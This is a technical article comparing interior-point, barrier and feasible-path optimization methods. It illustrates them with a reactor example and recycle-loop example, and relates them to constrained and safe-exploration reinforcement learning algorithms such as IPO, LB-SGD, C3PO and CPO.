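where $x$ now includes the slacks, $c$ collects all the equations, $\lambda$ holds their multipliers and $z$ holds the multipliers of the bounds. These are the KKT conditions with $\mu$ in place of zero.

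Solvers of this type are called "primal-dual" because each Newton step updates the variables and the multipliers together. The reactor example shows why this helps. Suppose the solver has found the solution for $\mu = 0.1$, with a gap of 0.048, and lowers $\mu$ to 0.01. A Newton step on the barrier problem, with the gap as the only unknown, would overshoot the limit by two and a half degrees. A primal-dual step works on the equations $z = 2(1+s)$ and $sz = \mu$ together, and brings the gap to 0.0066. A second step brings it to 0.0050, which is correct to four decimals.

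A Newton step can still be too long, so IPOPT shortens it to cover at most 99% of the remaining distance to any bound. Once $\mu$ falls below 0.01, this limit rises to a share of $1-\mu$. IPOPT uses separate step lengths for the variables and the bound multipliers, because with a single length, a limit on one step would also shorten the other.

IPOPT must then check whether the new point is better than the old one. The new point may have a lower objective but violate the equations more. Some earlier interior-point solvers added the two together in an exact penalty, which needs a weight. IPOPT instead uses a filter, a record of pairs of violation and barrier objective. Each later point must improve on every recorded pair in at least one of the two values. A new point must also reduce the violation or the objective slightly compared with the current point. When the current violation is small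 and the step is predicted to reduce the objective enough, the new point must reduce the objective, and reducing only the violation is not sufficient. If a point fails these tests, IPOPT may first try up to four corrections for the curvature of the constraints, and then halves the step until a point passes.

Once the remaining error in the equations is below $10\mu$, IPOPT replaces $\mu$ with the smaller of $0.2\mu$ and $\mu^{1.5}$. Starting at 0.1, this gives 0.02, 0.0028, 0.00015, 0.0000018 and 0.0000000025. The reductions accelerate because each solution is a better starting point for the next problem. Five reductions bring the reactor within about a hundred-millionth of a degree of its limit.

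When no acceptable step exists, IPOPT enters what Wächter and Biegler call the feasibility restoration phase. It drops the objective and minimizes the total violation of the equations, plus a small penalty for moving far from the current point. It gives every equation two non-negative slacks, one for each direction of error, and runs the same interior-point method on the relaxed problem. It returns to the original problem when the filter accepts the new point and the violation has fallen by at least 10%. If the violation settles at a minimum above zero, IPOPT reports that the problem is locally infeasible. The limits may conflict or the model may contain a mistake, but in a nonconvex problem a feasible point could still exist elsewhere.

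### An interior point can be outside the limits

Although IPOPT is called an interior-point method, its intermediate points are only guaranteed to satisfy the bounds. They need not satisfy the equations until the search converges. They may also break nonlinear inequalities, because IPOPT turns these into equations by adding slack variables.

Suppose an engineer enters the reactor's limit as $x^2 \le 4$ instead of $x \le 2$. IPOPT rewrites it as $x^2 - 4 + s = 0$ with $s \ge 0$. The search starts at the feasible point $x = 1$, $s = 3$, with $\mu = 0.1$ and both multipliers at $\mu/s$. The full Newton step would make $s$ negative, so IPOPT cuts it to about 80% of its length. The new point is $x = 2.49$ and $s = 0.03$. The slack is positive, as the rule requires, but the reactor is almost five degrees over its limit. The filter accepts the point because the objective has fallen sharply and the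 violation is far below the filter's maximum.

If the engineer had entered $x \le 2$ as a bound, every point would have respected it. This helps in plant models, which may contain the logarithm of a concentration, because IPOPT never evaluates the constraints where a variable has crossed its bound. But if a real-time optimization system ran out of time and sent out the latest point, that setpoint could still break the model's own limits. Intermediate points need to be feasible only if someone acts on them, and in RL the algorithm has to run each policy to learn from it.

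### A barrier in policy optimization

Liu, Ding and Liu (2019), in *IPO*, short for interior-point policy optimization, added a logarithmic barrier to PPO. With expected cost $J_C$ and budget $d$, the policy maximizes

$$L(\theta) + \frac{1}{t}\ln\big(d - J_C(\theta)\big),$$

where $L$ is PPO's usual objective and $1/t$ plays the part of $\mu$. IPO has no slacks, Newton steps, filter or restoration phase, and $t$ stays fixed during training.

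A fixed $t$ leaves a permanent gap between the barrier solution and the constrained optimum. Liu and colleagues' theorem states that with $m$ constraints the loss from this gap is at most $m/t$. The reactor results are consistent with this, since the extra loss in the table above is always below $\mu$. However, the proof relies on the same step as P3O's, which can fail when the problem is not convex. The cosine problem, with its limit of 0.5 on the sine, is a counterexample. At $t = 20$ the barrier problem has its minimum at about 22°, where the cosine exceeds the constrained optimum by 0.060, more than the theorem's bound of 0.05. The theorem also applies only to PPO's objective for one update, not to the reward that the policy finally earns.

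Liu and colleagues tested IPO on three simulated robot tasks, with ten runs each. IPO earned more reward than CPO and kept the constrained quantity lower. A multiplier method called PDO matched IPO on one task after a grid search over its settings, but its results varied more during training. In another test, they allowed a robot that gathers apples to hit an average of one bomb per episode. This limit was so loose that IPO and CPO both earned about as much reward as unconstrained training. CPO's average rose to the limit during training, while IPO's policy hit about 0.25 bombs per episode.

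Liu and colleagues consider $t$ easy to tune because reward and cost both rise with it, so a developer can find a good value by binary search. Belouadah and colleagues count IPO among the penalty methods that become too cautious or keep violating the constraint unless they are carefully tuned. Binary search works if reward and cost rise steadily with $t$, but each trial is a full training run, and a larger $t$ slowed convergence in Liu and colleagues' tests.

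A harder problem is that the starting policy may violate the limit. In the bomb task with its usual limit of 0.1, a randomly initialized policy hits about 0.8 bombs per episode. The barrier would then take the logarithm of $0.1 - 0.8 = -0.7$, which is undefined, and Liu and colleagues give no rule for this case. IPOPT can start from a point that violates its equations, and it can use its restoration phase if normal steps fail. A plain barrier on expected cost needs either a feasible starting policy or a separate training phase that first lowers the cost below the limit.

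### When the gap is a noisy estimate

The closer a policy comes to the limit, the more accurately the algorithm has to estimate the gap. Suppose the reactor's true gap is 0.005, as it is for $\mu = 0.01$, and each batch of episodes estimates it with a normal error of standard deviation 0.01, a tenth of a degree. About 31% of the estimates are negative, which leaves the logarithm undefined. Code that computes only the slope, $\mu/s$, may keep running, but the slope has the wrong sign and pushes the reactor further towards the limit. Reducing the chance of a negative estimate to one in a thousand takes about 38 times as many episodes per batch.

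Even a positive estimate of the gap can make the barrier's slope wrong. If the estimate is 0.001 instead of 0.005, the slope is 10 instead of 2. An error of $\sigma$ in the gap changes the slope by about $\mu\sigma/s^2$, so halving the gap quadruples the effect of the same error.

Usmanova, As and colleagues (2022), in *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, designed a method around this problem. Their LB-SGD is meant for settings such as tuning a machine, where every trial has to be safe and sensors give only noisy readings of the constraints. It averages several measurements at each point and subtracts an allowance for error, so that the true gap is very likely larger than the value it uses. It then limits the length of the next step to

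$$\frac{s}{2|\theta| + \sqrt{sM}},$$

where $s$ is the cautious estimate of the gap, $\theta$ is the slope of the constraint in the direction of the step, and $M$ bounds how fast that slope can change. A step of this length uses up at most half of the gap. The reactor's limit is a straight line with slope 1, so $M = 0$ and the longest permitted step is exactly $s/2$. From $x = 1.955$, the search could move no further than 1.9775, and it could never cross the limit.

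The guarantee that every trial is feasible with high probability depends on several assumptions. The developer must know a starting point with some room to spare, the bound $M$ for each constraint, and the size of the measurement noise. Near the boundary, there must also be a direction that leads away from all the nearby limits at once.

Staying safe this way takes many measurements. To keep the barrier's slope accurate near the limit, the algorithm must estimate the gap with an error of order $\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the target accuracy, and this takes about $1/\varepsilon^4$ measurements at each step. A whole nonconvex search takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^7$ measurements, so halving $\varepsilon$ takes 128 times as many. Usmanova and colleagues compare this with the known minimum of order $1/\varepsilon^4$ for searches without safety constraints, where halving $\varepsilon$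 takes 16 times as many. If the algorithm can measure only values and not gradients, the total also grows with the square of the number of variables. Safe methods that fit a statistical model of the whole function scale worse in computing time. On one 20-variable problem, LB-SGD took 2.7 seconds and one of these methods took 1,038 seconds, though LB-SGD can end in a local optimum.

Usmanova and colleagues tested LB-SGD in RL with an agent that learns a model of its environment from camera images and has about 588,000 policy weights. Three simulated robots first learned to reach a large goal area while avoiding obstacles. The resulting policy was the safe starting point for a harder task with a smaller goal. LB-SGD kept the cost within its limit after the switch for all three robots. An augmented Lagrangian reached a slightly higher final reward, but the cost rose quickly above the limit because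 the multiplier had to adapt to the new task. The formal guarantee did not cover this test because the learned model gave biased estimates. The result supports the design in practice, but only where an easier task can supply a safe policy.

*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to human judgements, without training a reward or cost model. Several people judge whether an answer meets a harmlessness requirement, and the algorithm converts the share who say yes into a margin. Under the usual logistic model, 73% saying yes corresponds to a margin of 1, and 50% to 0. The algorithm averages these margins over many answers and uses a cautious lower estimate of the average in the barrier.

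To find out which way to change the policy, the method perturbs the weights in random directions and has people compare the answers before and after. Because people read the perturbed policies' answers, Chen and colleagues require those policies to be safe too. Both answers in a pair use the same random seed, so they are identical unless the perturbation changes a choice of word. This removes much of the noise from the comparison.

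In a synthetic problem and a language-model test, the barrier method stayed inside the limit throughout training. A multiplier method repeatedly crossed the limit but came closer to the best possible reward. "Safe" here means that the average harmlessness score met the limit, not that every answer did.

The main obstacle is the number of judgements required. Chen and colleagues' bound is of order $1/\varepsilon^8 + d^5/\varepsilon^7$ for a policy with $d$ weights. Apart from constants, the second term is larger unless $\varepsilon$ is below $1/d^5$, which is 0.00001 for just ten weights. So although they point out that the leading term does not depend on $d$, the bound grows steeply with the size of the network at any accuracy a developer could achieve in practice.

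### A barrier that moves with the policy

IPO's permanent gap comes from a fixed barrier. IPOPT closes the gap by lowering $\mu$, but a developer who does the same in RL has to choose a schedule. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*, limit how much of the remaining budget each update may spend instead. In their earlier method, C-TRPO, an update that is expected to add $A$ to the cost when $b$ of the budget is left incurs a charge of

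$$\frac{b-A}{b} - \ln\frac{b-A}{b} - 1 .$$

C-TRPO limits how much each update may change the policy, and a barrier term counts towards that maximum. The term is 0.19 if the update uses half of the remaining cost budget, 1.40 if it uses 90%, and infinite if it uses all of it. Because the term depends on the remaining budget and not on a fixed location, the policy can approach the cost limit in ever smaller steps without leaving a permanent gap. Milosevic and colleagues show that the policies follow a central path as the step size approaches zero. If the policy is already over budget, the term is undefined, and C-TRPO ignores reward and reduces cost until the policy is back within budget, much as IPOPT does in its restoration phase.

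The newer method, C3PO, replaces the logarithm with an exact penalty on any update that uses more than 5% of the room left under the cost limit. With a limit of 25 and a current cost of 5, the next update can raise the cost by 1 without penalty, and it takes at least 14 updates to use half of the remaining 20. If the policy is over the limit, the formula becomes P3O's penalty, so C3PO doesn't need a feasible starting policy or a recovery phase.

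Milosevic and colleagues ran eight tasks with a cost limit of 25 and five runs per method. The PID column refers to Stooke and colleagues' multiplier controller.

| Task | C3PO: return | C3PO: cost | C-TRPO: return | C-TRPO: cost | PID: return | PID: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,043 | 15.0 | 3,019 | 13.2 | 3,205 | 26.2 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,458 | 13.3 | 2,841 | 12.1 | 3,036 | 26.5 |
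| Humanoid | 5,389 | 1.2 | 5,746 | 12.2 | 5,877 | 20.3 |
| Hopper | 1,674 | 9.9 | 1,621 | 17.7 | 1,657 | 18.6 |
| CarButton | 2.3 | 53.4 | 1.1 | 34.0 | −1.2 | 23.8 |
| PointGoal | 23.8 | 37.9 | 19.3 | 23.3 | 6.1 | 21.8 |
| RacecarCircle | 25.9 | 5.0 | 29.5 | 20.2 | 8.1 | 33.3 |
| PointPush | 4.5 | 20.2 | 1.0 | 25.3 | 1.0 | 22.8 |

C3PO finished within the limit on six tasks, but on CarButton its cost was more than twice the limit. Its high returns on CarButton and PointGoal are therefore weak evidence of its merit as a constrained method. C-TRPO also met the limit on six tasks and exceeded it by only 0.3 on PointPush. Milosevic and colleagues argue that staying feasible from early in training improves the final reward, because a policy that reaches the limit too soon can get stuck in a poor local optimum. The results for PointPush fit this argument. On Humanoid and RacecarCircle, however,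 C3PO's cost was no more than a fifth of the limit and its return was lower than C-TRPO's, so approaching the limit slowly can also reduce the final reward.

### Relaxed barriers

Control engineers had already met the problem of a barrier with no value outside the limit, since a disturbance can push a plant over its limit at any time. A relaxed barrier uses the logarithm only while the gap is larger than some small $\delta$. Below that, a quadratic curve with the same value, slope and curvature at $\delta$ takes over and continues past the limit:

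$$B(s) = \begin{cases} -\ln s & \text{if } s > \delta,\\[4pt] \dfrac12\left[\left(\dfrac{s-2\delta}{\delta}\right)^2 - 1\right] - \ln\delta & \text{if } s \le \delta. \end{cases}$$

The controller can now compute a plan from any state, but the barrier no longer guarantees that the plan stays inside. For the reactor with $\mu = 0.01$, the result depends on $\delta$:

| $\delta$ | Reactor temperature relative to the limit |
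|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.05 degrees below |
| 0.01 | at the limit |
| 0.02 | 0.4 degrees above |
| 0.1 | 6 degrees above |

The relaxed barrier has a slope of $2\mu/\delta$ at the limit. If the slope is less than the multiplier, the loss outweighs the barrier and the reactor overheats. So the developer needs a rough idea of the multiplier, as with an exact penalty.

In return, the relaxed barrier works much better with noisy estimates. When the gap is below $\delta$, the barrier's slope changes linearly with the gap, so the effects of overestimates and underestimates cancel on average. With $\delta = 0.01$ and the estimation error that made the logarithm fail 31% of the time, the average slopes balance within a hundredth of a degree of the limit. Individual updates still fluctuate, and the curvature near the limit is still 100, so steps must stay small.

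MPC researchers have recovered part of the lost guarantee. For plants with linear dynamics, *Relaxed Logarithmic Barrier Function Based Model Predictive Control of Linear Systems* (2015) bounds how far the plant can exceed each limit, in terms of the starting state and $\delta$. *A stabilizing iteration scheme for model predictive control* (2016) gives a bound that shrinks over time for a controller that improves its plan step by step. An engineer can therefore check in advance whether the worst violation would be tolerable. These bounds require a known model of the plant, which a model-free RL algorithm does not have.

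RL researchers relax barriers too, sometimes without using the name. In their experiments, Usmanova and colleagues replaced any estimated gap below a small value $a$ with $a$, which prevents division by zero or by a negative number. This replacement also caps the barrier's slope at $\mu/a$, so the barrier can hold a limit only if $\mu/a$ exceeds the multiplier. P2BPO, a 2024 method whose name refers to a "permeable" barrier, replaces P3O's penalty with a smooth curve that continues past the limit. In Milosevic and colleagues' tests, its final cost was so high that they left it out of their summary chart. They suspect this happened because P2BPO has no coefficient to scale the penalty, which would leave its slope too small wherever the multiplier is large.

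## Deciding whether every intermediate step must be feasible

A barrier keeps a search inside a limit at every step, but it slows the search or requires many extra measurements. The extra work is wasted if nobody acts on the intermediate points. Process engineers have faced this trade-off since the early 1980s, first with the balance equations of a flowsheet and later with its operating limits.

### Two ways around a recycle loop

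Suppose 100 kmol/h of a substance A enters a plant and joins a recycle stream of $R$ kmol/h. Half of the A that enters the reactor turns into product. A separator then sends a fraction $r$ of the unreacted A back to the start, and the rest leaves the plant. The recycle stream must satisfy

$$R = 0.5\,r\,(100+R).$$

The engineer chooses $r$. Let profit be $0.5(100+R) - 0.005R^2$, the amount of product minus a handling cost for the recycle. Profit is highest, at 62.5, when $R = 50$ and $r = 2/3$.

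$R$ appears on both sides of the balance because what enters the reactor depends on what comes out of it. A feasible-path method solves the balance for every value of $r$ it tries. At $r = 0.5$, it might start from $R = 0$ and calculate each unit in turn, which gives a separator return of 25. Starting the next pass from 25 gives 31.25, and further passes give 32.8, 33.2 and 33.3, which is close enough to the exact value of 33.33. The method calculates the profit only after these passes, then chooses another $r$ and has to go around the loop several times again.

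An infeasible-path method treats $r$ and $R$ as separate unknowns and the balance as an equality constraint that must hold only at the end. The usual algorithm, sequential quadratic programming (SQP), approximates the constraints as linear and the objective as quadratic at each step, then solves that simpler problem to choose the next point. Starting from $r = 0.5$ and $R = 0$, the first step goes to $r = 0.75$ and $R = 50$. The streams don't match there, because the separator would return 56.25 but the mixer is supposed to receive 50. The second step reaches the solution, $r = 2/3$ and $R = 50$. The search has gone around the loop once per point, whereas the feasible path took five rounds for a single value of $r$.

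*Infeasible path optimization with sequential modular simulators* (Biegler and Hughes, 1982) made this approach practical for commercial software. Sequential modular simulators calculate a plant unit by unit, in the order material flows, and a "convergence block" repeats each loop until the recycle stream matches its guessed value. Infeasible-path methods already worked with simulators that solve all the equations at once, but most commercial modular simulators could not use them. Biegler and Hughes had the user replace the convergence block with an optimization block, which adjusts the recycle guess and the design choices together. The optimizer handles only 10 or 20 variables because the simulator still calculates everything inside the units.

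### Equations and limits need separate answers

Suppose the recycle compressor can handle at most 55 kmol/h. The optimum, at 50, is within this limit, and so are both steps of the infeasible path. But if a deadline stops the search after the first step, the engineer is left with $r = 0.75$ and a predicted recycle of 50. That prediction is within the limit only because the intermediate point violates the mass balance. A plant run at $r = 0.75$ would settle at a recycle of 60, which is too much for the compressor.

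A feasible path that stopped at $r = 0.5$ would give a lower profit, 61.1, but the plant would behave as predicted. If it stopped at $r = 0.75$, the simulation would show a recycle of 60, and the engineer would know not to use the result. In process engineering, "feasible path" usually means that each step satisfies the model's equations, but a step may still violate operating limits. Other methods can satisfy every limit at a step that doesn't yet satisfy the equations, but that step describes an impossible plant, so it doesn't show that a real one would stay within the limits.

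### When the model has no solution along the way

A feasible path also needs a simulation that works for every choice the optimizer tries. Biegler's *Advanced Optimization Strategies for Integrated Dynamic Process Operations* describes a reactor that turns o-xylene into phthalic anhydride. The reactions release so much heat that the temperature can run away, which engineers prevent by diluting the catalyst with inert material in some zones of the bed. For many choices of dilution, feed rate and wall temperature, the simulated temperature grows without bound, so the simulator fails and the optimization stops.

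The alternative treats the temperature and composition at many points along the bed as separate, bounded variables and imposes the reactor's equations as constraints between neighbouring points. The solver satisfies these equations only at the optimum, so it never has to simulate a runaway. Biegler's model had over 7,800 variables and constraints. IPOPT, the interior-point solver from the previous section, found a local optimum for a four-zone bed in about 20 seconds. That bed produced 34% more per unit volume than a uniform one, and its temperature stayed below 680 K.

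Plants that are unstable without control cause similar trouble. If deviations double at every time step, an initial error of 0.001 grows to about 1,000 after twenty steps. When a simulation runs forward from the initial state, this growth makes the optimizer's gradients huge and unreliable. Treating the intermediate states as variables with bounds keeps each one in a sensible range.

### A reactor held at an unstable point

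Martinsen, Biegler and Foss (2004), in *A new optimization algorithm with application to nonlinear MPC*, tested how much each kind of feasibility helps a controller. They simulated a stirred tank with two feeds. With both feeds at their normal rates, the concentration in the tank has steady states at 0.633, 2.72 and 7.07 mol/m³. The middle one is unstable, and the controller had to hold the tank there. At the tenth time step, the concentration of one feed rose by 50%. The controller received no warning and could detect the change only through its effect on the tank. If the controller had not responded, the concentration in the tank would have ended up at 15.94 mol/m³.

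Martinsen and colleagues also capped the amount of the substance leaving the tank, at 5.65. At the setpoint this flow is 5.44, so the cap came into play only after the disturbance. They compared several SQP methods, three of which differ in what they keep feasible:

- sOPT simulates the tank at every step, so the equations always hold.
- rOPT solves the equations and the optimization together, so neither the equations nor the cap has to hold until the end.
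- rFOPT, their new algorithm, works like rOPT but keeps the cap satisfied at every step.

An ordinary SQP direction often runs along a limit, and if the limit curves, even a short step can cross it. rFOPT therefore tilts the direction slightly towards the inside of the feasible region and reduces the tilt as it nears the solution. It solves three small problems per step instead of one. One gives the tilted direction, another gives a correction for curvature, and another gives the untilted direction, which sets the next tilt. Martinsen and colleagues expected several advantages, including more reliable control when the limits are hard and one fewer penalty weight to choose.

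The table lists times in seconds for the whole simulated run, with a horizon of twelve steps and exact derivatives. Its rows are four standard methods for turning the tank's differential equations into steps. Explicit methods calculate the next state directly, while implicit methods solve an equation to find it.

| Time-stepping method | sOPT | rOPT | rFOPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit Euler | 3.3 | 6.2 | 14 |
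| Runge–Kutta (explicit) | 5.9 | 11 | 20 |
| Implicit Euler | 24 | 6.7 | 16 |
| Lobatto (implicit) | 35 | 7.7 | 14 |

Martinsen and colleagues write that keeping the cap satisfied tripled the computation, but across their settings rFOPT took between 1.3 and 3.3 times as long as rOPT, typically about twice. They found no benefit from rFOPT in this case. sOPT was fast when simulating the tank took little computation and slow otherwise, though the comparison somewhat favors it because they stopped it before it had fully converged. sOPT also failed when they required each plan to end exactly at the setpoint, a common way to guarantee stability.

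The cap did not hold in the simulated tank either. For one step after the disturbance, the published states and the cap's formula give these flows:

| | Predicted flow | Measured flow |
|---|---|---|
| With the cap of 5.65 | 5.65 | 5.81 |
| Without the cap | 5.81 | 5.97 |

The plan met the cap exactly, but the tank exceeded it by 0.16. The prediction was also 0.16 too low without the cap. The error came from the controller's model, which did not include the change in the feed, so making every intermediate step feasible could not have removed it. Including the cap still halved the excess.

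### Stopping before the solver has finished

Despite these results, Martinsen and colleagues prefer feasible paths for predictive control. An SQP solver's running time is hard to predict, and a controller must adjust the valves on schedule. If the equations hold at every solver step, the controller can stop the solver at the deadline and use the latest plan, which the plant can at least carry out. They add that if the equations don't hold at every step, the usual stability guarantees no longer hold when the solver is stopped early, even with a perfect model.

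The argument supports sOPT much more than rFOPT. If rFOPT stops before converging, its plan respects the cap but may violate the tank's equations, like the recycle of 50 that would really have been 60. Stopping sOPT early gives plans that satisfy the equations but can exceed the cap. Martinsen and colleagues found that these violations were small, and considered them acceptable here but not necessarily elsewhere.

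One compromise that adds little computation is to search along an infeasible path and reserve enough time for one simulation at the end. In the recycle example, simulating the plant once at $r = 0.75$ would reveal the overloaded compressor. The controller could then fall back on the rest of its previous plan. This works only if the simulation converges, and failure to converge is the main weakness of feasible-path methods on unstable plants.

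### Why feasible paths have lasted

The reasoning so far implies that engineers who design plants offline should mostly use infeasible paths, since nobody builds the intermediate designs, but many don't. In a 2017 article quoted on the American Institute of Chemical Engineers' website, Biegler wrote that practitioners still tend to see optimization as a "glorified case study", in which a search technique reruns a simulation until it finds the best answer. He accepted that such tools are effective.

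One reason feasible paths are widely used is that companies already own simulators with specialized routines for difficult units. Another is their good convergence, the reason Ma, Gao and colleagues (2024) give in *Improved SQP and SLSQP Algorithms for Feasible Path-based Process Optimisation*. Detailed models of distillation columns are strongly nonlinear, and a solver that has to satisfy thousands of such equations while also optimizing may never find a point where they all hold. On a feasible path, the optimizer handles only the few free variables, and the simulator can use whatever methods help it solve the rest.

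One such trick is pseudo-transient continuation, which adds artificial dynamics to a steady-state model and simulates them until the model reaches a steady state. In *Novel Feasible Path Optimization Algorithms for Optimal Process Design Using Rigorous Models*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2020) found this robust but slow. They combined it with ordinary steady-state simulation and solved several complex design problems to local optimality.

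Keeping the simulator separate introduces numerical noise. A simulator stops when its errors fall below some tolerance, such as $10^{-5}$, so its results contain small errors that vary from run to run. If an optimizer estimates the slope of the profit by changing a variable by $10^{-4}$ and simulating again, two errors of $10^{-5}$ can shift the estimate by 0.2. Near the optimum, where the true slope is close to zero, the optimizer may then go in the wrong direction. The 2024 algorithms accept a small step after a fixed number of failed attempts to find a better one, and they discard their estimate of the curvature only if the search direction is clearly wrong.

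Those algorithms also deal with a problem that reappears in RL, which is that the straight-line approximations can contradict each other even if the real constraints don't. Suppose a variable must satisfy $x^2 \ge 1$ and $x \le 2$, and the search is at $x = 0.1$. The line that approximates $x^2$ there reaches 1 only at $x = 5.05$, which is above the limit of 2. The simplified problem therefore has no solution, although any value from 1 to 2 would satisfy the real constraints. Ma, Gao and colleagues relax the approximated constraints with a heavily penalized slack variable and, if the search still doesn't move, switch to a second form of relaxation. Some earlier algorithms stopped at this point and reported, sometimes wrongly, that the original problem was infeasible.

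Infeasible-path methods have also borrowed from feasible-path methods. In *A novel approach for infeasible path optimization of distillation-based flowsheets*, Seidel, Hoffmann and colleagues (2020) leave only a few variables to the optimizer and calculate the rest of each column stage by stage. The two families now differ mainly in which equations they solve inside the loop and which they leave to the optimizer.

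In a recent variation, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning and Adaptive Sampling Powered Feasible Path Algorithm for Black-box Optimization*, replace the simulation with a surrogate, a neural network fitted to earlier simulations. Every step is then feasible in the sense that it satisfies the surrogate's equations, but it satisfies those of the detailed model only as well as the network approximates that model. On a standard test plant with five free variables, the search came close to the true optimum with 200 simulations concentrated near the promising region, but converged elsewhere with 1,000 simulations spread evenly over the whole range.

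### When every step is an experiment

An engineer without a trustworthy model can optimize a running plant directly by changing the settings, waiting, measuring and changing them again. The plant always satisfies its mass balance, so the engineer no longer has to enforce those equations. But each intermediate point is now a real operating condition, and one that overheats the plant can do damage.

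Bunin, François and Bonvin (2013), in *Sufficient Conditions for Feasibility and Optimality of Real-Time Optimization Schemes*, worked out conditions that keep every such experiment within its limits. Let $u_k$ be the settings in experiment $k$ and $g_j$ the measured value of limit $j$. The main condition is

$$g_j(u_k) + \sum_i \kappa_{ji}\,\lvert u_{k+1,i} - u_{k,i}\rvert \le 0,$$

where $\kappa_{ji}$ is an upper bound on how fast limit $j$ can change with setting $i$. The sum is the worst that the move could do, so if it is no larger than the remaining room, the next experiment is safe whatever the direction.

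The reactor has a limit of $x \le 2$ and starts at $x = 0$, and the true rate of change is 1. If the engineer uses a cautious bound of 2, each step can use half of the remaining gap, so the reactor goes to 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on. A bound that is too high therefore only slows the search. A bound that is too low removes the protection. If the engineer wrongly believes that the rate is at most 0.5, the condition allows a step of 4, and the reactor can go straight to its preferred temperature of 3, ten degrees over the limit.

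With several settings, this condition alone can trap the search at a poor point. At a point exactly on a limit there is no room left, so the condition forbids every move, including moves back inside. Bunin and colleagues therefore require that once the plant comes within a chosen distance of a limit, the next step must move away from that limit and improve the objective. They also keep the step short enough that curvature can't turn the improvement into a loss. When no direction both leads away from the limit and improves the objective, the plant is close to a point that meets the KKT conditions.

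These directions depend on the slopes of the real plant, which are slow to measure. The simplest method is to change one setting at a time. At a plant like the one at Daesan, with about 30 free settings and four hours between updates, measuring a single set of slopes this way would take five days. Engineers can instead estimate the slopes from a model, but they then need a further allowance for the error in those estimates.

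### Exploration in a simulator and on real equipment

An RL algorithm is more like an engineer running experiments than a flowsheet optimizer. It runs each policy to see what happens, so the only constraints it can violate along the way are the limits. If the multiplier on those limits starts at zero, the algorithm follows an infeasible path, violating them in the early rounds.

In a simulator, the only harm from those early violations is lost computing time. They can even be useful, since an algorithm trained without any overheating has no data on where overheating begins. On real equipment, every violation during training is an overheated batch or a collision. Researchers use the term "safe exploration" for the problem of keeping such violations rare while the policy is still learning.

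Meeting a CMDP budget in every round of training is a weaker form of safety than it sounds, because the permitted cost adds up across episodes. In Safety Gym's simulated robot tasks, an episode lasts 1,000 steps and the standard budget is 25 units of cost per episode. Training a simple robot takes about ten million steps, or 10,000 episodes, so a robot whose cost stayed exactly at the budget throughout would incur 250,000 units.

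### Constrained Policy Optimization

The best-known attempt to keep every RL policy within its budget is Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which Joshua Achiam, David Held, Aviv Tamar and Pieter Abbeel published in 2017. Like SQP, it solves a simplified problem at each update. Let $\Delta$ be the change in the policy's weights, $a$ the slope of the expected reward, $b$ the slope of the expected cost and $c$ the amount by which the current policy is over its budget, which is negative if there is room to spare. CPO solves

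$$\max_\Delta\; a^\top \Delta \quad\text{subject to}\quad c + b^\top\Delta \le 0, \qquad \tfrac12\,\Delta^\top H \Delta \le \delta .$$

The first constraint is a straight-line approximation of the budget. The second is a trust region, which limits how far the policy can move because the approximations become unreliable over larger steps. The matrix $H$ measures how strongly a change in the weights alters the action probabilities, so the algorithm can make larger changes to weights that have less effect. CPO then checks the new policy against the same batch of data and shortens the step if the estimated cost is over budget.

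For the reactor, let $H = 1$ and $\delta = 0.02$, so that each update can change $x$ by at most 0.2, or two degrees. Starting at $x = 1$, CPO raises $x$ to 2 in five updates and stays there. Starting at $x = 3$, it would have to cool the reactor by ten degrees to satisfy the first constraint, but the trust region allows only two, so the simplified problem has no solution, much like the contradictory approximations in SQP. CPO then takes a recovery step, which ignores the reward and reduces the cost as fast as the trust region allows. The reactor takes five updates to return to its limit, and the four policies in between all overheat it.

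CPO can also exceed the cost limit after starting within it. Its linear approximation of the cost is rarely exact, although the trust region keeps this error small. Sampling error usually matters more. Once the policy reaches the limit, each update moves it to where the estimated cost equals the limit, so if the estimates are as often too low as too high, about half of the updates end with a true cost above the limit. A biased cost critic would shift the policy persistently to one side of the limit.

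Achiam and colleagues proved a bound on the violation after an update, even with exact estimates of reward and cost. With a discount factor $\gamma$, the new policy's cost exceeds the budget by at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\;\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest amount, over all states, by which the new policy's choice of action changes the expected future cost. For $\delta = 0.01$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 1$, the bound is 1,400. Beside a budget of 25 it offers no practical assurance. It shows that smaller updates are safer, but halving the permitted violation requires a $\delta$ four times smaller.

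### How CPO compared with multipliers

In the original experiments, CPO kept simulated robots closer to their limits than a multiplier method did. Two years later, Alex Ray, Achiam and Dario Amodei got the opposite result in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which introduced Safety Gym. They added multipliers to PPO and to TRPO, an older algorithm with the same kind of trust region as CPO. Both versions mostly met the safety limit by the end of training. CPO earned more reward but still exceeded the limit in nearly all the environments, which the researchers attributed to errors in its approximations. Achiam had led the work on CPO, so a careless reimplementation is an unlikely explanation.

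Later comparisons mostly agree. In the P3O experiments, CPO exceeded the limit on both tasks, while PPO with a multiplier stayed within it on both. CPO's successors have narrowed the difference, and one of them, C-TRPO, met the limit on one more task than the PID-controlled multiplier did.

These figures describe policies at the end of training, so they are weak evidence about safe exploration, which was CPO's purpose. A multiplier method can finish within budget after thousands of episodes far above it. Ray and colleagues therefore also reported the average cost per step over all of training. The LB-SGD test in the previous section also tracked costs during training, and the barrier did better than the multiplier. The evidence favours multipliers over CPO for training in a simulator. For training on real equipment, it favours methods that start from a known safe policy and take cautious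 steps, though almost all of that evidence comes from simulators.

### Choosing a path

1. Establish whether anything outside the computer will act on an intermediate point. In offline design and in RL inside a simulator, nothing does. Judge the method by its final result and its running time, and ignore violations along the way.
2. For an offline problem with a model, simulate a few dozen random choices of the free variables. If nearly all of them converge, put an optimizer around the existing simulator. If many fail, as they would for the runaway reactor, solve the equations and the optimization together.
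3. If a deadline may interrupt the solver, make sure that the equations hold for whatever plan it leaves behind, either by simulating at every step or by reserving time for one simulation at the end. Check the limits on the simulated result, and keep an earlier plan ready in case it fails.
4. If each step is an experiment on real equipment, write down a starting point that is known to be safe, an upper bound on how fast each limit can change, and the size of the measurement error. Use these to restrict every step. If nobody can supply them, do the exploring in a simulator.
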